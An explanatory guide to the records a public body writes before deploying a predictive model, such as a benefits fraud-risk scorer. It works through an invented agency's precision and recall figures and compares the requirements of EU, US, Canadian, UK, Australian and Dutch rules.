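# Recording the intended use, risk assumptions and limits of a predictive model before a public body deploys it

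## What the record is and what it has to describe

In a pre-deployment record, a public body states what a predictive model is for, the assumptions behind its risk estimate, the limits on its use, and which official accepts the remaining risk. The body writes the record before the model influences any decision about a real person. A predictive model here means software that uses past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new one. *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), a guide the Alan Turing Institute wrote for a British ministry, gives examples from across the public sector: predicting the risk of patients arriving in emergency rooms, categorising children as at risk at home, and sorting visa applications by likelihood of fraud. Laws and government policies in several countries now require some version of the record, under various names.

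### From a case to a decision

Software computes a score from the data on a case. A threshold that somebody has picked separates the scores that raise a flag from those that do not. An official then acts on the flagged case.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most of the country's benefits, runs a simple tool of this kind on the messages claimants send its staff. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the software searches each message for certain words and phrases and multiplies the matches by weights to get a probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above the chosen threshold, the software flags the message as urgent. The weights come from training, in which developers fit the software to old cases with known outcomes.

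The department also runs a model with more at stake for the claimant. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance on their first payment. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reports that a model gives each request a risk score and that DWP staff review those above a threshold. According to the department's published description, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an employee then looks at all the relevant information and approves or declines the request. The employee does not see the risk score or know that a model sent the case, and DWP mixes in requests from a control group. This review process is separate from the model. If DWP showed employees the score, the model's predictions would stay the same, but the decisions might well change. The record therefore has to describe the whole process, including what the official sees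 and has the power to do.

The threshold needs its own description. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used the language model GPT-4o in eight reasonable set-ups to sort 1,200 questions from the British Parliament by topic. If every answer scoring below 0.99 had gone to a human, between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers would have been reviewed, depending on the set-up. The procedure for extracting a score from the model's output strongly affected that share. A benefits model produces its scores differently, but a threshold of 0.99 would still mean little without a record of what the score measures and how it is produced.

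### An invented agency and its figures

The running example is an invented benefits agency. It handles 40,000 claims a year and overpays 2,000 of them, and its staff have time to review 4,000. The agency sets the threshold to flag the 4,000 highest-scoring claims. Reviewers find 800 overpayments among these. They would expect to find 200 in a random sample of the same size.

| | Overpaid | Correct | All claims |
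|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,200 | 34,800 | 36,000 |
| All claims | 2,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 |

Four quantities summarise the table, and the record needs all of them.

- The base rate is the share of all claims that the agency really overpaid: 2,000 of 40,000, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged claims that deserved the flag: 800 of 4,000, or 20%.
- Recall is the share of overpaid claims that got a flag: 800 of 2,000, or 40%.
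- The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that got a flag anyway: 3,200 of 38,000, or 8.4%.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes the model look better than it is. The false positive rate is 8.4%, which is the share of people with claims in order who end up in the review pile. A supplier's brochure is more likely to give this figure than the precision. The precision is 20%, because 80% of the people in the review pile had claims that were in order.

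Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the model gets right, is an even worse summary. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of an inbox where 90% of incoming emails are spam in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). A filter that labels everything as spam would be 90% accurate but useless. In the invented agency, the model is right about 35,600 of 40,000 claims, or 89%, while a model that never flagged anything would be right about 95%.

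Precision also cannot exceed 50% unless the agency reviews fewer claims. It reviews 4,000 claims and only 2,000 are overpaid, so even a perfect ranking would send 2,000 correct claims to review. With a real model, fewer reviews usually mean more missed overpayments. The ICO describes the same trade-off when it says that an organisation that wants to find as many positive cases as possible may have to accept more false positives. The right balance depends on how a review affects the claimant. A suspended payment is more serious than a day's delay, and the table contains no information about either.

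The base rate belongs to the population, and the model has no control over it. The arithmetic is short:

precision = recall × base rate ÷ share of claims flagged = 0.40 × 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.20

If the agency's true base rate were 2.5%, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the model would flag about 3,680 claims, of which 400 would be overpaid. Precision would drop to about 11%, even though the software had not changed.

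Real agencies often do not know their base rate. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament, DWP's top official concedes that the department has no programme of random checks to measure the exact share of advance requests that are fraudulent (Schofield, 2025). The department infers the level of fraud from wider statistics, and its estimate for 2024/25 ranges from £0 million to £60 million. The example is optimistic in assuming that the invented agency knows its base rate is 5% and that reviewers recognise every overpayment they look at.

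### Three layers of documentation

Developers, the public body and the public need different documentation. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and concluded that no single format can serve all readers equally well. It helps to document a public body's model in three separate layers: the technical documentation, the governance record and the public summary.

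The developers provide the technical documentation, which covers the training data, the type of model, how they trained it and the test results. It should include a figure such as 40% recall but not a judgement on whether 40% is good enough, because a developer, often at another company, cannot decide how many needless reviews the agency should tolerate. Yorke makes the general point that tests show how outputs behave but cannot alone determine what variation is acceptable for a particular use or who should answer for that judgement. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026), a paper about language models in government, notes that the usual documents for models and datasets contain little about how an organisation has configured a model for a particular deployment.

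The public summary is for citizens, journalists and members of parliament. DWP's summary of the advances model gives the purpose, the role of the employee and the post of the senior responsible owner. DWP uses an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act to withhold the model's version and architecture, the training data and the scale of use. In the field for risks and mitigations, DWP concludes that concerns about discrimination or unfair treatment are "minimal" but lists no risks. This is fairly typical. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, found that public registers rarely ask for risks at all.

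The governance record sits between the two, and the public body owns it even when it has bought the model. It records the decision that the model serves, the risk that the body has accepted, and the acceptance of that risk by a person with the authority to give it. The other layers normally contain none of these.

DWP's data protection impact assessment for the same advances model, a redacted internal document, is an analysis of how the use of personal data could harm people. It has a table of risks, whereas the public summary has a conclusion. One entry is that the historic data used for training may contain "socially constructed biases, inaccuracies and mistakes". The form requires three scores for each risk, calculated as impact times likelihood: before any safeguards, at the time of the assessment, and after all planned safeguards. DWP calls the second score "residual" and the third "target",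 although "residual risk" more commonly means the risk left once the planned safeguards are in place, which is DWP's target score. At the end of the form, the senior responsible owner, or someone acting for that person, signs off by answering YES to the statement "I understand and accept the risks as described in the risk assessment."

The assessment covers only data protection, so it is only part of the record. For example, a benefits model can handle data lawfully and still waste 3,200 people's time.

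The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) defines accepting a risk as choosing to acknowledge it and take no further action to reduce it. Under the toolkit, this is appropriate when the risk is within the organisation's tolerance, which senior leaders set. For the invented agency, a named official has to accept that each year about 3,200 claimants with correct claims will go through a review and 1,200 overpayments will go unnoticed. Both numbers result from the model, threshold and number of reviewers that someone at the agency chose, and the developers would not regard either as a fault.

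An agency could write one document for everybody by publishing the record in full, and there is a good case for doing so where nothing in it helps fraudsters. Starting from the public summary works less well, because an agency will leave things out of a public text that its own officials need. Winecoff and Bogen separate documentation from transparency for a related reason. An agency can document a model thoroughly without showing outsiders anything, and the documents it publishes may omit the most relevant details even when somebody inside has written them down.

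### Why the agency writes it before launch

Before launch, the agency can move the threshold, drop a data field, train the model on a different outcome or give up the idea. Changes are harder after launch, when it has trained staff, a queue of claims and possibly a contract. Winecoff and Bogen describe repairing a running system by returning to an older version that performs worse or applying a quick patch that may not fully solve the problem. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* is based on the same reasoning, that an organisation can deal with risks best if it identifies them at the outset.

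Developers also forget why they made a design choice. If they did not write down their reasons at the time, reconstructing them is slow and error-prone, as Winecoff and Bogen report from earlier studies. Software has trouble documenting these reasons automatically. Even careful researchers can lose evidence, as Yorke did after running 17 set-ups in April 2026. The raw outputs vanished with the cloud environment that stored them, and labels and scores survived for only eight of the set-ups.

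The record also lets people compare later results with what the agency originally expected. The agency writes down that it expects to find 800 overpayments in 4,000 reviews, compared with 200 if it selected cases at random. If it finds 500 in the first year, nobody can later claim that it had expected 500.

The agency needs to define the baseline for comparison as well as the target. DWP (2025), in its fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model*, reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at identifying fraudulent advances than a random sample. That sample, however, combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". Taken literally, this rules out a ratio above two, because if half the sample is high-risk, its fraud rate is at least half the high-risk rate. Presumably DWP weighted the sample back to the real mix of requests, or meant something else by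 the phrase. Either way, readers should not compare the 2.9 with the invented agency's fourfold gain, which compares the model with a simple random draw from all claims. A sentence written in advance about how to calculate the comparison would have prevented this confusion.

This argument is based on how projects work, and the direct evidence for it is limited. Winecoff and Bogen, who favour documentation, found little empirical research linking it to better governance outcomes.

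### The parts of the record, in order

Existing templates begin in broadly similar ways. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency starts its assessment form with the name of the use, a contact officer, the executive who will sign off, the project's current stage and the next review date, followed by the purpose and expected benefits. The Alan Turing Institute starts with a project summary, including questions about the intended use and the out-of-scope uses people might attempt. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), a proposal for city governments, sets out a one-page authorising document with the accountable official at the top and the disallowed uses right after the intended one.

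The invented agency completes its record in this order:

1. Identification: the name of the use, the contact officer, the next review date and the responsible owner, meaning the named official who answers for the model's use.
2. Intended use: which decision the model informs, for whom, by whom and how, together with the uses that the agency forbids.
3. Target variable: the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, and the reasons for choosing it.
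4. Assumptions log: each statement that must be true for the risk estimate to hold, with its evidence, a person responsible and a way to check it.
5. Risk level: how badly and how widely the use could harm people, and what safeguards follow from that.
6. Limits and stop conditions: the boundaries within which the agency may use the model, and the events that oblige the owner to suspend it.
7. Supplier's facts: what the developer has disclosed, if the agency did not build the model itself, with the gaps marked.
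8. Sign-off: the owner's acceptance of the residual risk, and the changes that will reopen the record.

Each part draws mostly on answers from earlier parts. For instance, the agency cannot sensibly set a minimum for precision until it has decided which outcome counts as a hit. The supplier's facts are the exception, because they are recorded in part 7 but parts 3 to 6 depend on many of them. The agency therefore sends its questions to the supplier as soon as it has drafted the intended use, and completes part 7 when the answers arrive.

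## Which laws and policies require a record, and what each asks for

Each government covered here requires some of the record's eight parts, but none requires all eight in a single document. The invented agency's legal duties would depend on its country, on whether it built or bought the model and, in the United States, on how its officials classified the use. The table shows the requirements as of December 2026.

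| Regime | Who writes | Trigger | Main contents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, provider | Developer or seller | Marketing a high-risk system or putting it into service | Risk management, technical documentation, instructions for use | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, deployer | Public body using the system | First use of a high-risk system | Fundamental rights impact assessment in six parts | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2030 for older systems |
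| US, M-25-21 | Federal agency | AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Impact assessment in seven parts | In force; deadline passed on 3 April 2026 |
| Canada, directive | Senior official in charge of the programme | System makes or supports an administrative decision | Algorithmic Impact Assessment, bias tests, reviews | In force for systems developed or bought since April 2020 |
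| UK, transparency standard | Central government body | Significant influence on a decision about the public, or direct contact with the public | Public record of the tool | Mandatory since February 2024, in phases |
| Australia, AI policy | Owner of the use case | Among others, material influence on administrative decisions | Impact assessment, register entry | In effect since 15 December 2025, with duties phased in |
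| Netherlands | Public body | Government policy, no general statute | Human rights assessment, register entry | Assessment since 2021, register since 2022 |

### The EU provider's documents

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its documentation requirements on high-risk systems, and Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model that picks claims for overpayment review probably falls under this entry, since a review can lead to a reduced or reclaimed payment. Under Article 6(3), a provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. Scoring claimants from their personal data is almost certainly profiling.

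The provider of a high-risk system has three main documentation duties. Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates them for the intended purpose (the use specified in the provider's instructions and sales material) and for foreseeable misuse. It then takes measures to address them and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand.

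Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, including the design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the training data, the system's accuracy for particular groups, the foreseeable unintended outcomes, and why the performance metrics are appropriate. The provider keeps this file for the supervisory authorities, and the Act gives customers no general right to read it.

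Article 13 requires the provider to give the customer instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, known circumstances that may create risks, the input data it needs and human oversight measures. For an agency that bought its model, these instructions are the main source of facts that the law guarantees. An agency that develops a model itself and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it has to write all the documentation.

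In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the final text published by the Council of the EU, small firms and "small mid-caps" may now supply the elements of Annex IV on a simplified form. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of digital rights groups, puts the limit for small mid-caps at 750 employees and €150 million in turnover, and objects that company size is a poor guide to risk. The objection holds for a benefits model, because the number of claimants it wrongly flags does not depend on the supplier's size. The form must still contain the same elements, so how much detail is lost will depend on its design.

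### The EU deployer's rights assessment

Article 27 is the closest the AI Act comes to the governance record. It applies to bodies governed by public law and to private companies that provide public services, as well as to users of credit scoring and of risk pricing for life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, a web page that reproduces the amended article, gives the six required elements:

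- (a) the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose
- (b) the period and frequency of use
- (c) the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the provider's information
- (e) how the deployer will carry out human oversight
- (f) the measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

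For the invented agency, element (b) takes a single line, such as "daily, from launch until the next review date". Element (c) takes more thought, because the people affected include claimants whose claims are in order but are reviewed anyway.

The deployer must finish the assessment before first using the system. In similar cases, it may rely on its own earlier assessment or one by the provider. It must update the information if any element changes, and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. A public authority must also register its use of the system in an EU database and include a summary of the findings.

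The rights assessment was originally to "complement" the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires. Under the Omnibus, the deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in. EDRi accepts that this can avoid duplicate work but fears that agencies will declare the data protection assessment sufficient and skip the rest. The rest matters because some harm comes from the automation itself or from data that is not personal. The amended article permits cross-references only where the data protection assessment already meets an obligation, so skipping the rest would be unlawful, but detecting it depends on how closely regulators read what they receive.

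The European Commission is preparing a standard form for the fundamental rights impact assessment. It published a draft on 16 November 2026, which the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes as a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27. The EU's AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. An explanatory notice covers questions such as which deployers have to do an assessment and when. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, but the call for agencies willing to test the draft on one of their own systems closed on 4 December 2026. Deployers will have to use the final version, so an agency drafting its assessment now can follow the six elements but should expect to move its answers into a different form.

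### When the EU duties begin

The provider's and deployer's duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, and has been in force since 27 July according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The legislators say, in the text from the Council of the EU, that they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. EDRi replies that better guidance and funding would have solved that problem, and that the delay rewards providers who get their systems onto the market before the deadline.

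Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act largely exempts systems already on the market or in service before the deadline, unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation, makes the exemption wider than it first appears. The grace period applies to a system's type and model, and starts when the first unit is sold. Suppose a supplier sold a claims model to one agency in 2026, and the invented agency buys the same model, unchanged, in 2029. On the recital's wording, the supplier can deliver it without meeting the new requirements. It is less clear whether the invented agency could also postpone its own rights assessment, because the recital is mainly about providers. Postponing it on that basis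 would be a legal risk, and the agency needs the assessment by August 2030 anyway.

Despite the delay until the end of 2027, the General Data Protection Regulation already requires European agencies to complete a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people. An agency launching a claims model this month therefore needs to complete one first. The assessment has to describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them.

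### The United States: a duty that depends on two words

American federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-21. This memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, covers all executive agencies but not national security systems. It exempts the intelligence agencies from its risk management duties.

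Those duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on someone's rights or privacy, on access to things such as housing, credit, jobs or critical government services, on health and safety, or on infrastructure and strategic assets. The memorandum lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. One covers benefits, including decisions on applications, checks of continued eligibility, penalties and fraud detection. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

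Before deploying a high-impact use, the agency completes an impact assessment with seven parts:

- A. the intended purpose and expected benefit, with metrics or qualitative analysis, compared with the existing process
- B. the quality and suitability of the data and the model
- C. the potential impacts on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned mitigations
- D. the schedule and procedures for reassessment
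- E. the costs and expected savings
- F. the results of a review by someone in the agency who did not work on the development
- G. the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

Testing before launch, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a route for appeals are separate duties. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has certified them, the people affected can opt in and out where possible, and the agency applies the normal practices where practicable. The memorandum gives no figure for "limited". The invented agency could probably call a trial on 500 claims a pilot, but it could hardly use that term for a full year of 4,000 reviews.

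Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed these practices, and had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA reported that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its published inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update and did not respond.

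Other agencies avoided the duties by reclassifying their systems. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records management system was not high-impact, and the Department of Energy decided the same about two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Some of these changes may well be right, since an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision. But FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that only 12% of about 3,600 listed uses across the government were high-impact. In a further 110 cases, agencies first presumed that the use was high-impact and then decided that it was not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, found that in many of these cases the agency argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden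 administration's version of the policy, would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is much easier to determine.

In August 2026 the federal personnel office gave agencies a narrow reading of "principal basis". FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes the office's view that AI output is generally not a principal basis when an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic" and then adopts the result. On this reading, most uses of AI to evaluate job applicants need no impact assessment. The office adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a use. It has to accept this because Vought allows a use to be high-impact with or without human oversight. In its view, the official's own examination is what justifies the decision. This works if the official starts from the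 evidence, but it works badly if an official with 200 applications reads only the summaries of the top 20.

For the invented agency, the test's result depends on which decision it is applied to. A reviewer decides from the file whether a claimant was overpaid, so the score is arguably not a principal basis for reducing the benefit. But the earlier decision to open a review is based only on the score. The memorandum covers "decisions or actions" and lists fraud detection as a separate category, so the better reading is that it covers selecting people for review, provided that the review has a significant effect on them.

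A similar dispute came up at the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that backs loans to small firms. Its inspector general examined a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the agency's inventory. Managers maintained that the pilot was not high-impact, a classification that became public only through the inspector general's review. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the inspector general disagreed because the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The agency accepted six recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

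On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from the defence authorisation act for 2019, which an executive order cannot amend, so the memorandum appears to stand. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. That period ended on 28 November. If Congress or OMB adopted a narrower definition, fewer systems would need an assessment.

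### Canada: any contribution to a decision

Canada's federal rule can cover a system even if it isn't the principal basis for a decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision. An administrative decision is one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, and the guide's examples include launching an investigation into a person's conduct. The guide also lists fraud probabilities, client scores and triage by machine-defined criteria as in scope. The invented agency's model would be covered for several of these reasons.

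The directive also applies regardless of the technology used. It covers a simple set of rules that replaces human judgement, but not a check that an applicant meets a minimum age of 18 set by regulations. It covers pilots as soon as their outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, so it has no equivalent of the American exemption for pilots. Systems developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt until someone significantly modifies them.

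The directive covers about 97 institutions but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which runs the tax system and pays out several large benefits. The Canadian agency most like the invented one may therefore be exempt.

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019), as amended in April 2023, requires the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone else named by the head of the department, to complete a scored questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The official must publish the final results before the system goes into production. The result determines how strict the official's other duties are. These include testing for unintended bias, checking that the data is relevant and accurate, having experts review the system and publishing a summary of their review, analysing effects by gender and other characteristics, planning for human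 intervention, and getting legal advice from the concept stage onwards. After launch, the department publishes information on how effective the system is. The government amended the directive again in June 2025 and still requires the assessment before production.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government departments, and those of their agencies that deal with the public, to publish a record for each tool that interacts directly with the public or has a significant influence on a decision about people. A tool that only sorts or scores cases within a larger process can have such an influence. The policy's examples include a tool that scores people on the spot to decide whom to check. The first phase covered 16 ministries and the tax authority. Local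 councils, which run many services for vulnerable people, are outside the mandatory scope for now.

The record names the tool's owner and describes the tool's purpose, role in the decision, data, technical design, risks and mitigations. Departments can leave out whatever they could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, as DWP did with most of the technical details of its advances model. Suppliers' trade secrets can also justify leaving information out, but the policy warns departments against applying that exemption broadly.

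The UK duty to complete a transparency record starts when a tool reaches its pilot phase, and the policy applies to tools that an organisation is "currently using". A department can therefore meet the standard with a record written after the model has begun to affect people, so agencies can't rely on it as a pre-deployment record. British law does require a data protection impact assessment beforehand, a duty the UK kept when it left the EU.

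The second version of Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect on 15 December 2025. For each use case in scope, agencies must name an accountable owner, record the use case in an internal register and assess its impact. Material influence on administrative decisions is one criterion that brings a use case into scope, and a model that ranks benefit claims would easily meet it. The defence portfolio and the national intelligence community are exempt, and the duties phase in during 2026 and 2027. Because the register is internal, claimants in Australia can read less about a use case than claimants in Britain can, although the accountable owner has more to answer for within the agency.

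### The Netherlands and the childcare benefits affair

The Dutch instruments date from the years after a scandal involving a model that was used for much the same purpose as the one in the running example. The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk that they were wrong. Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores but did not learn why they had scored high. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

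Parents under review could lose their whole allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, because for years the Dutch tax administration applied an all-or-nothing rule. It demanded tens of thousands of euros back from some parents and wrongly treated many as fraudsters. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom lost their savings or homes, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the use of nationality in the risk model was unlawful and discriminatory, and it fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021.

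A proper record might have caught part of this, because whoever wrote it would have struggled to explain why the model needed the applicant's nationality and who might be harmed. It would not have changed the repayment rule, which did most of the financial damage and did not come from the model, but it might have shown how the rule and the model combined.

In 2021 the Dutch interior ministry published a Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment that Utrecht University had developed for it. A team from several disciplines answers four sets of questions, which cover the reasons for using an algorithm, the data and the algorithm itself, its use in practice, and the fundamental rights it affects. The last set includes whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. In 2022 the lower house of parliament passed a motion asking the government to make such an assessment mandatory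 before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. The government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022.

At first, no statute imposed a general duty to use either instrument. Dutch ministries committed to registering their high-risk algorithms, and other public bodies could join. From December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will impose a legal duty for high-risk systems, and a Dutch agency that has answered the national questions will already have most of the answers it needs.

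### What all the regimes require and what only some do

All of these laws and policies require the agency to write down what the system is for, how it could harm people and what the agency will do about it. They all also address the role of the human official in some way, but their other requirements differ. M-25-21 makes human oversight a separate duty rather than one of the seven parts of the assessment.

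In the United States, the person who accepts the risk has to sign, and an executive signs the Australian assessment form. Canada makes a senior official responsible by rank. In the EU, Article 27 requires "arrangements for internal governance" but not a name or signature, so an agency can meet the legal minimum without anyone accepting the risk.

Only the American assessment requires a comparison with the existing process before launch, and only Article 27 requires a statement of the period and frequency of use. The British standard and the Dutch register are mainly meant to make information public, and Canada publishes the results of each assessment. The EU publishes a summary and sends the full assessment to a regulator. American agencies publish an inventory with a few fields for each use, but can keep the assessment internal.

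Neither Article 27 nor M-25-21 explicitly requires an agency to state the model's precision. An agency could answer every question in either list without disclosing that 80% of the claims its model flags are in order. Conscientious officials would include that figure under the risks of harm rather than write only that some claimants may experience delays.

These laws and policies cover assumptions least. Annex IV explicitly requires them, but only from the provider and only in a file the deployer may never see. The lists of what American and European public bodies must record do not mention them.

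The invented agency can meet the requirements of several laws and policies with one record if part 1 also gives the model's legal classification, the reasons for it and the name of the official who decided. Its entry reads, "We treat this model as high-risk because the score alone decides who is reviewed, and a review can lead to a reduced or reclaimed payment." A similar entry would have settled the argument at the Small Business Administration, or at least recorded the managers' reasons before the watchdog asked for them.

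## Stating what the model may and may not be used for

The invented agency first drafts part 2 of its record, the intended use, as one sentence: "The model supports staff in detecting incorrect claims and makes our checks more efficient." Nobody at the agency would object to this sentence, because it doesn't rule out any use of the model. The fraud team could cite it to justify opening investigations based on the score, and a team leader could cite it to justify stopping payments.

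### Eight things the statement has to settle

A usable statement specifies the decision, the population, the point in the process, the output shown, who sees it, the actions it may and may not lead to, and the current process the model replaces. The agency's sentence specifies none of these.

The decision the model will inform matters most, because nobody can judge an error rate without knowing it. "Detecting incorrect claims" could mean choosing which files a reviewer reads or concluding that a claimant owes money. A precision of 20% may be good enough for choosing files. If the agency sent repayment demands to everyone the model flagged, four out of five would go to people who owe nothing.

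The population matters because test results hold only for people like those in the test. The agency's 40,000 claims a year are all new. People who have drawn the benefit for ten years may be overpaid less often, and that lower base rate would reduce the model's precision.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on when in the process it occurs. A review before the first payment delays money for someone who may have none, while a later review can run as payments continue.

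The statement should say what form the output takes, which could be a number, a rank, a coloured marker or a file in a queue. A reviewer who sees "0.93" next to a name may keep searching until something turns up. Without the score, the reviewer has to find the error in the file itself. The statement should also name the specific roles that see the output, because the IT department needs them to set access rights and "staff" could mean anyone from the call centre to the director.

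The statement needs to list forbidden actions as well as permitted ones, since people tend to assume that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed. If it allows reviewers to open a review but doesn't mention payments, some offices will suspend payments during the review and others won't.

The agency can't judge the model's benefit without comparing it with the current process. Until now, team leaders have picked 4,000 claims a year with a checklist of warning signs, and reviewers have found 480 overpayments among them. The model is expected to find 800, which is 600 more than a random draw would find but only 320 more than the checklist finds. The responsible owner should weigh the 320 extra overpayments against the risks. The agency can also return to the checklist if it has to switch the model off.

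A statement with eight elements can still run to forty pages. A sensible test is to include a detail if changing it would change who could be harmed, or how badly. By this test, the statement would include whether payments continue during a review but not the name of the server.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in EU law

The EU's AI Act uses a related term, "intended purpose", which the provider sets. Article 3(12), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines it as the use the provider intends for the system, in a particular setting and under particular conditions, as stated in the instructions for use, the sales material and statements, and the technical documentation. Sales material therefore counts as much as the manual. If a provider's slides show a claims model picking people for prosecution, the provider can't easily argue later that it meant the model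 only to sort files.

The agency's intended use can be narrower than the supplier's intended purpose, and usually should be. If the agency goes beyond that purpose, it may take on the provider's legal duties, which part 7 of the record covers. An agency that built its own model is also the provider, so its documents define the intended purpose.

Under Article 3(13), reasonably foreseeable misuse is a use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". An official can misuse the model without meaning any harm, for example by checking the score before granting a hardship payment when the model's intended purpose is only to choose files for review. Other systems can also lead to misuse. If the agency's case-management software automatically imports every available field and displays it on the claimant's page, hundreds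 of officials will see the score although nobody decided to show it to them.

How a provider words a system's purpose can also decide whether the strictest rules apply to it. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, the European Commission says it will treat a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider's documents present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do.

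On the European Commission's reading, a supplier can't exclude high-risk uses merely by saying so in its terms of service if the product's overall presentation, examples or positioning promote them. The supplier has to describe any limitation clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials. Suppose a company sells "risk scoring for any organisation that handles cases" and forbids high-risk uses in clause 14 of its terms, but prints a benefits office's success story in its brochure. Its product is high-risk despite clause 14. The supplier may never have prepared the documentation that the Act requires for such a system, so an agency that finds a contradiction between the brochure and the contract has reason to ask questions before signing.

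The European Commission gives a practical example very close to the invented agency's model. A system analyses applications for essential benefits and flags some for further investigation, and a human case handler then assesses whether each flagged claim is fraudulent. The Commission classifies this system as high-risk because the flag determines which applications face scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. The draft also counts a check made after a preliminary award as an evaluation of eligibility, including when the check shows that the person was overpaid and must repay some of the money. If the final text keeps these passages, the agency can change "probably" to "yes" in its legal classification.

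The words "supports staff" in the agency's sentence would make no difference, because under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose falls under one of the listed uses. Human involvement can matter only when a provider claims the exemption for procedural or preparatory tasks, and a model that profiles claimants can't use that exemption. If one module computes the score and another fills the queue, the Commission assesses them together where their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals.

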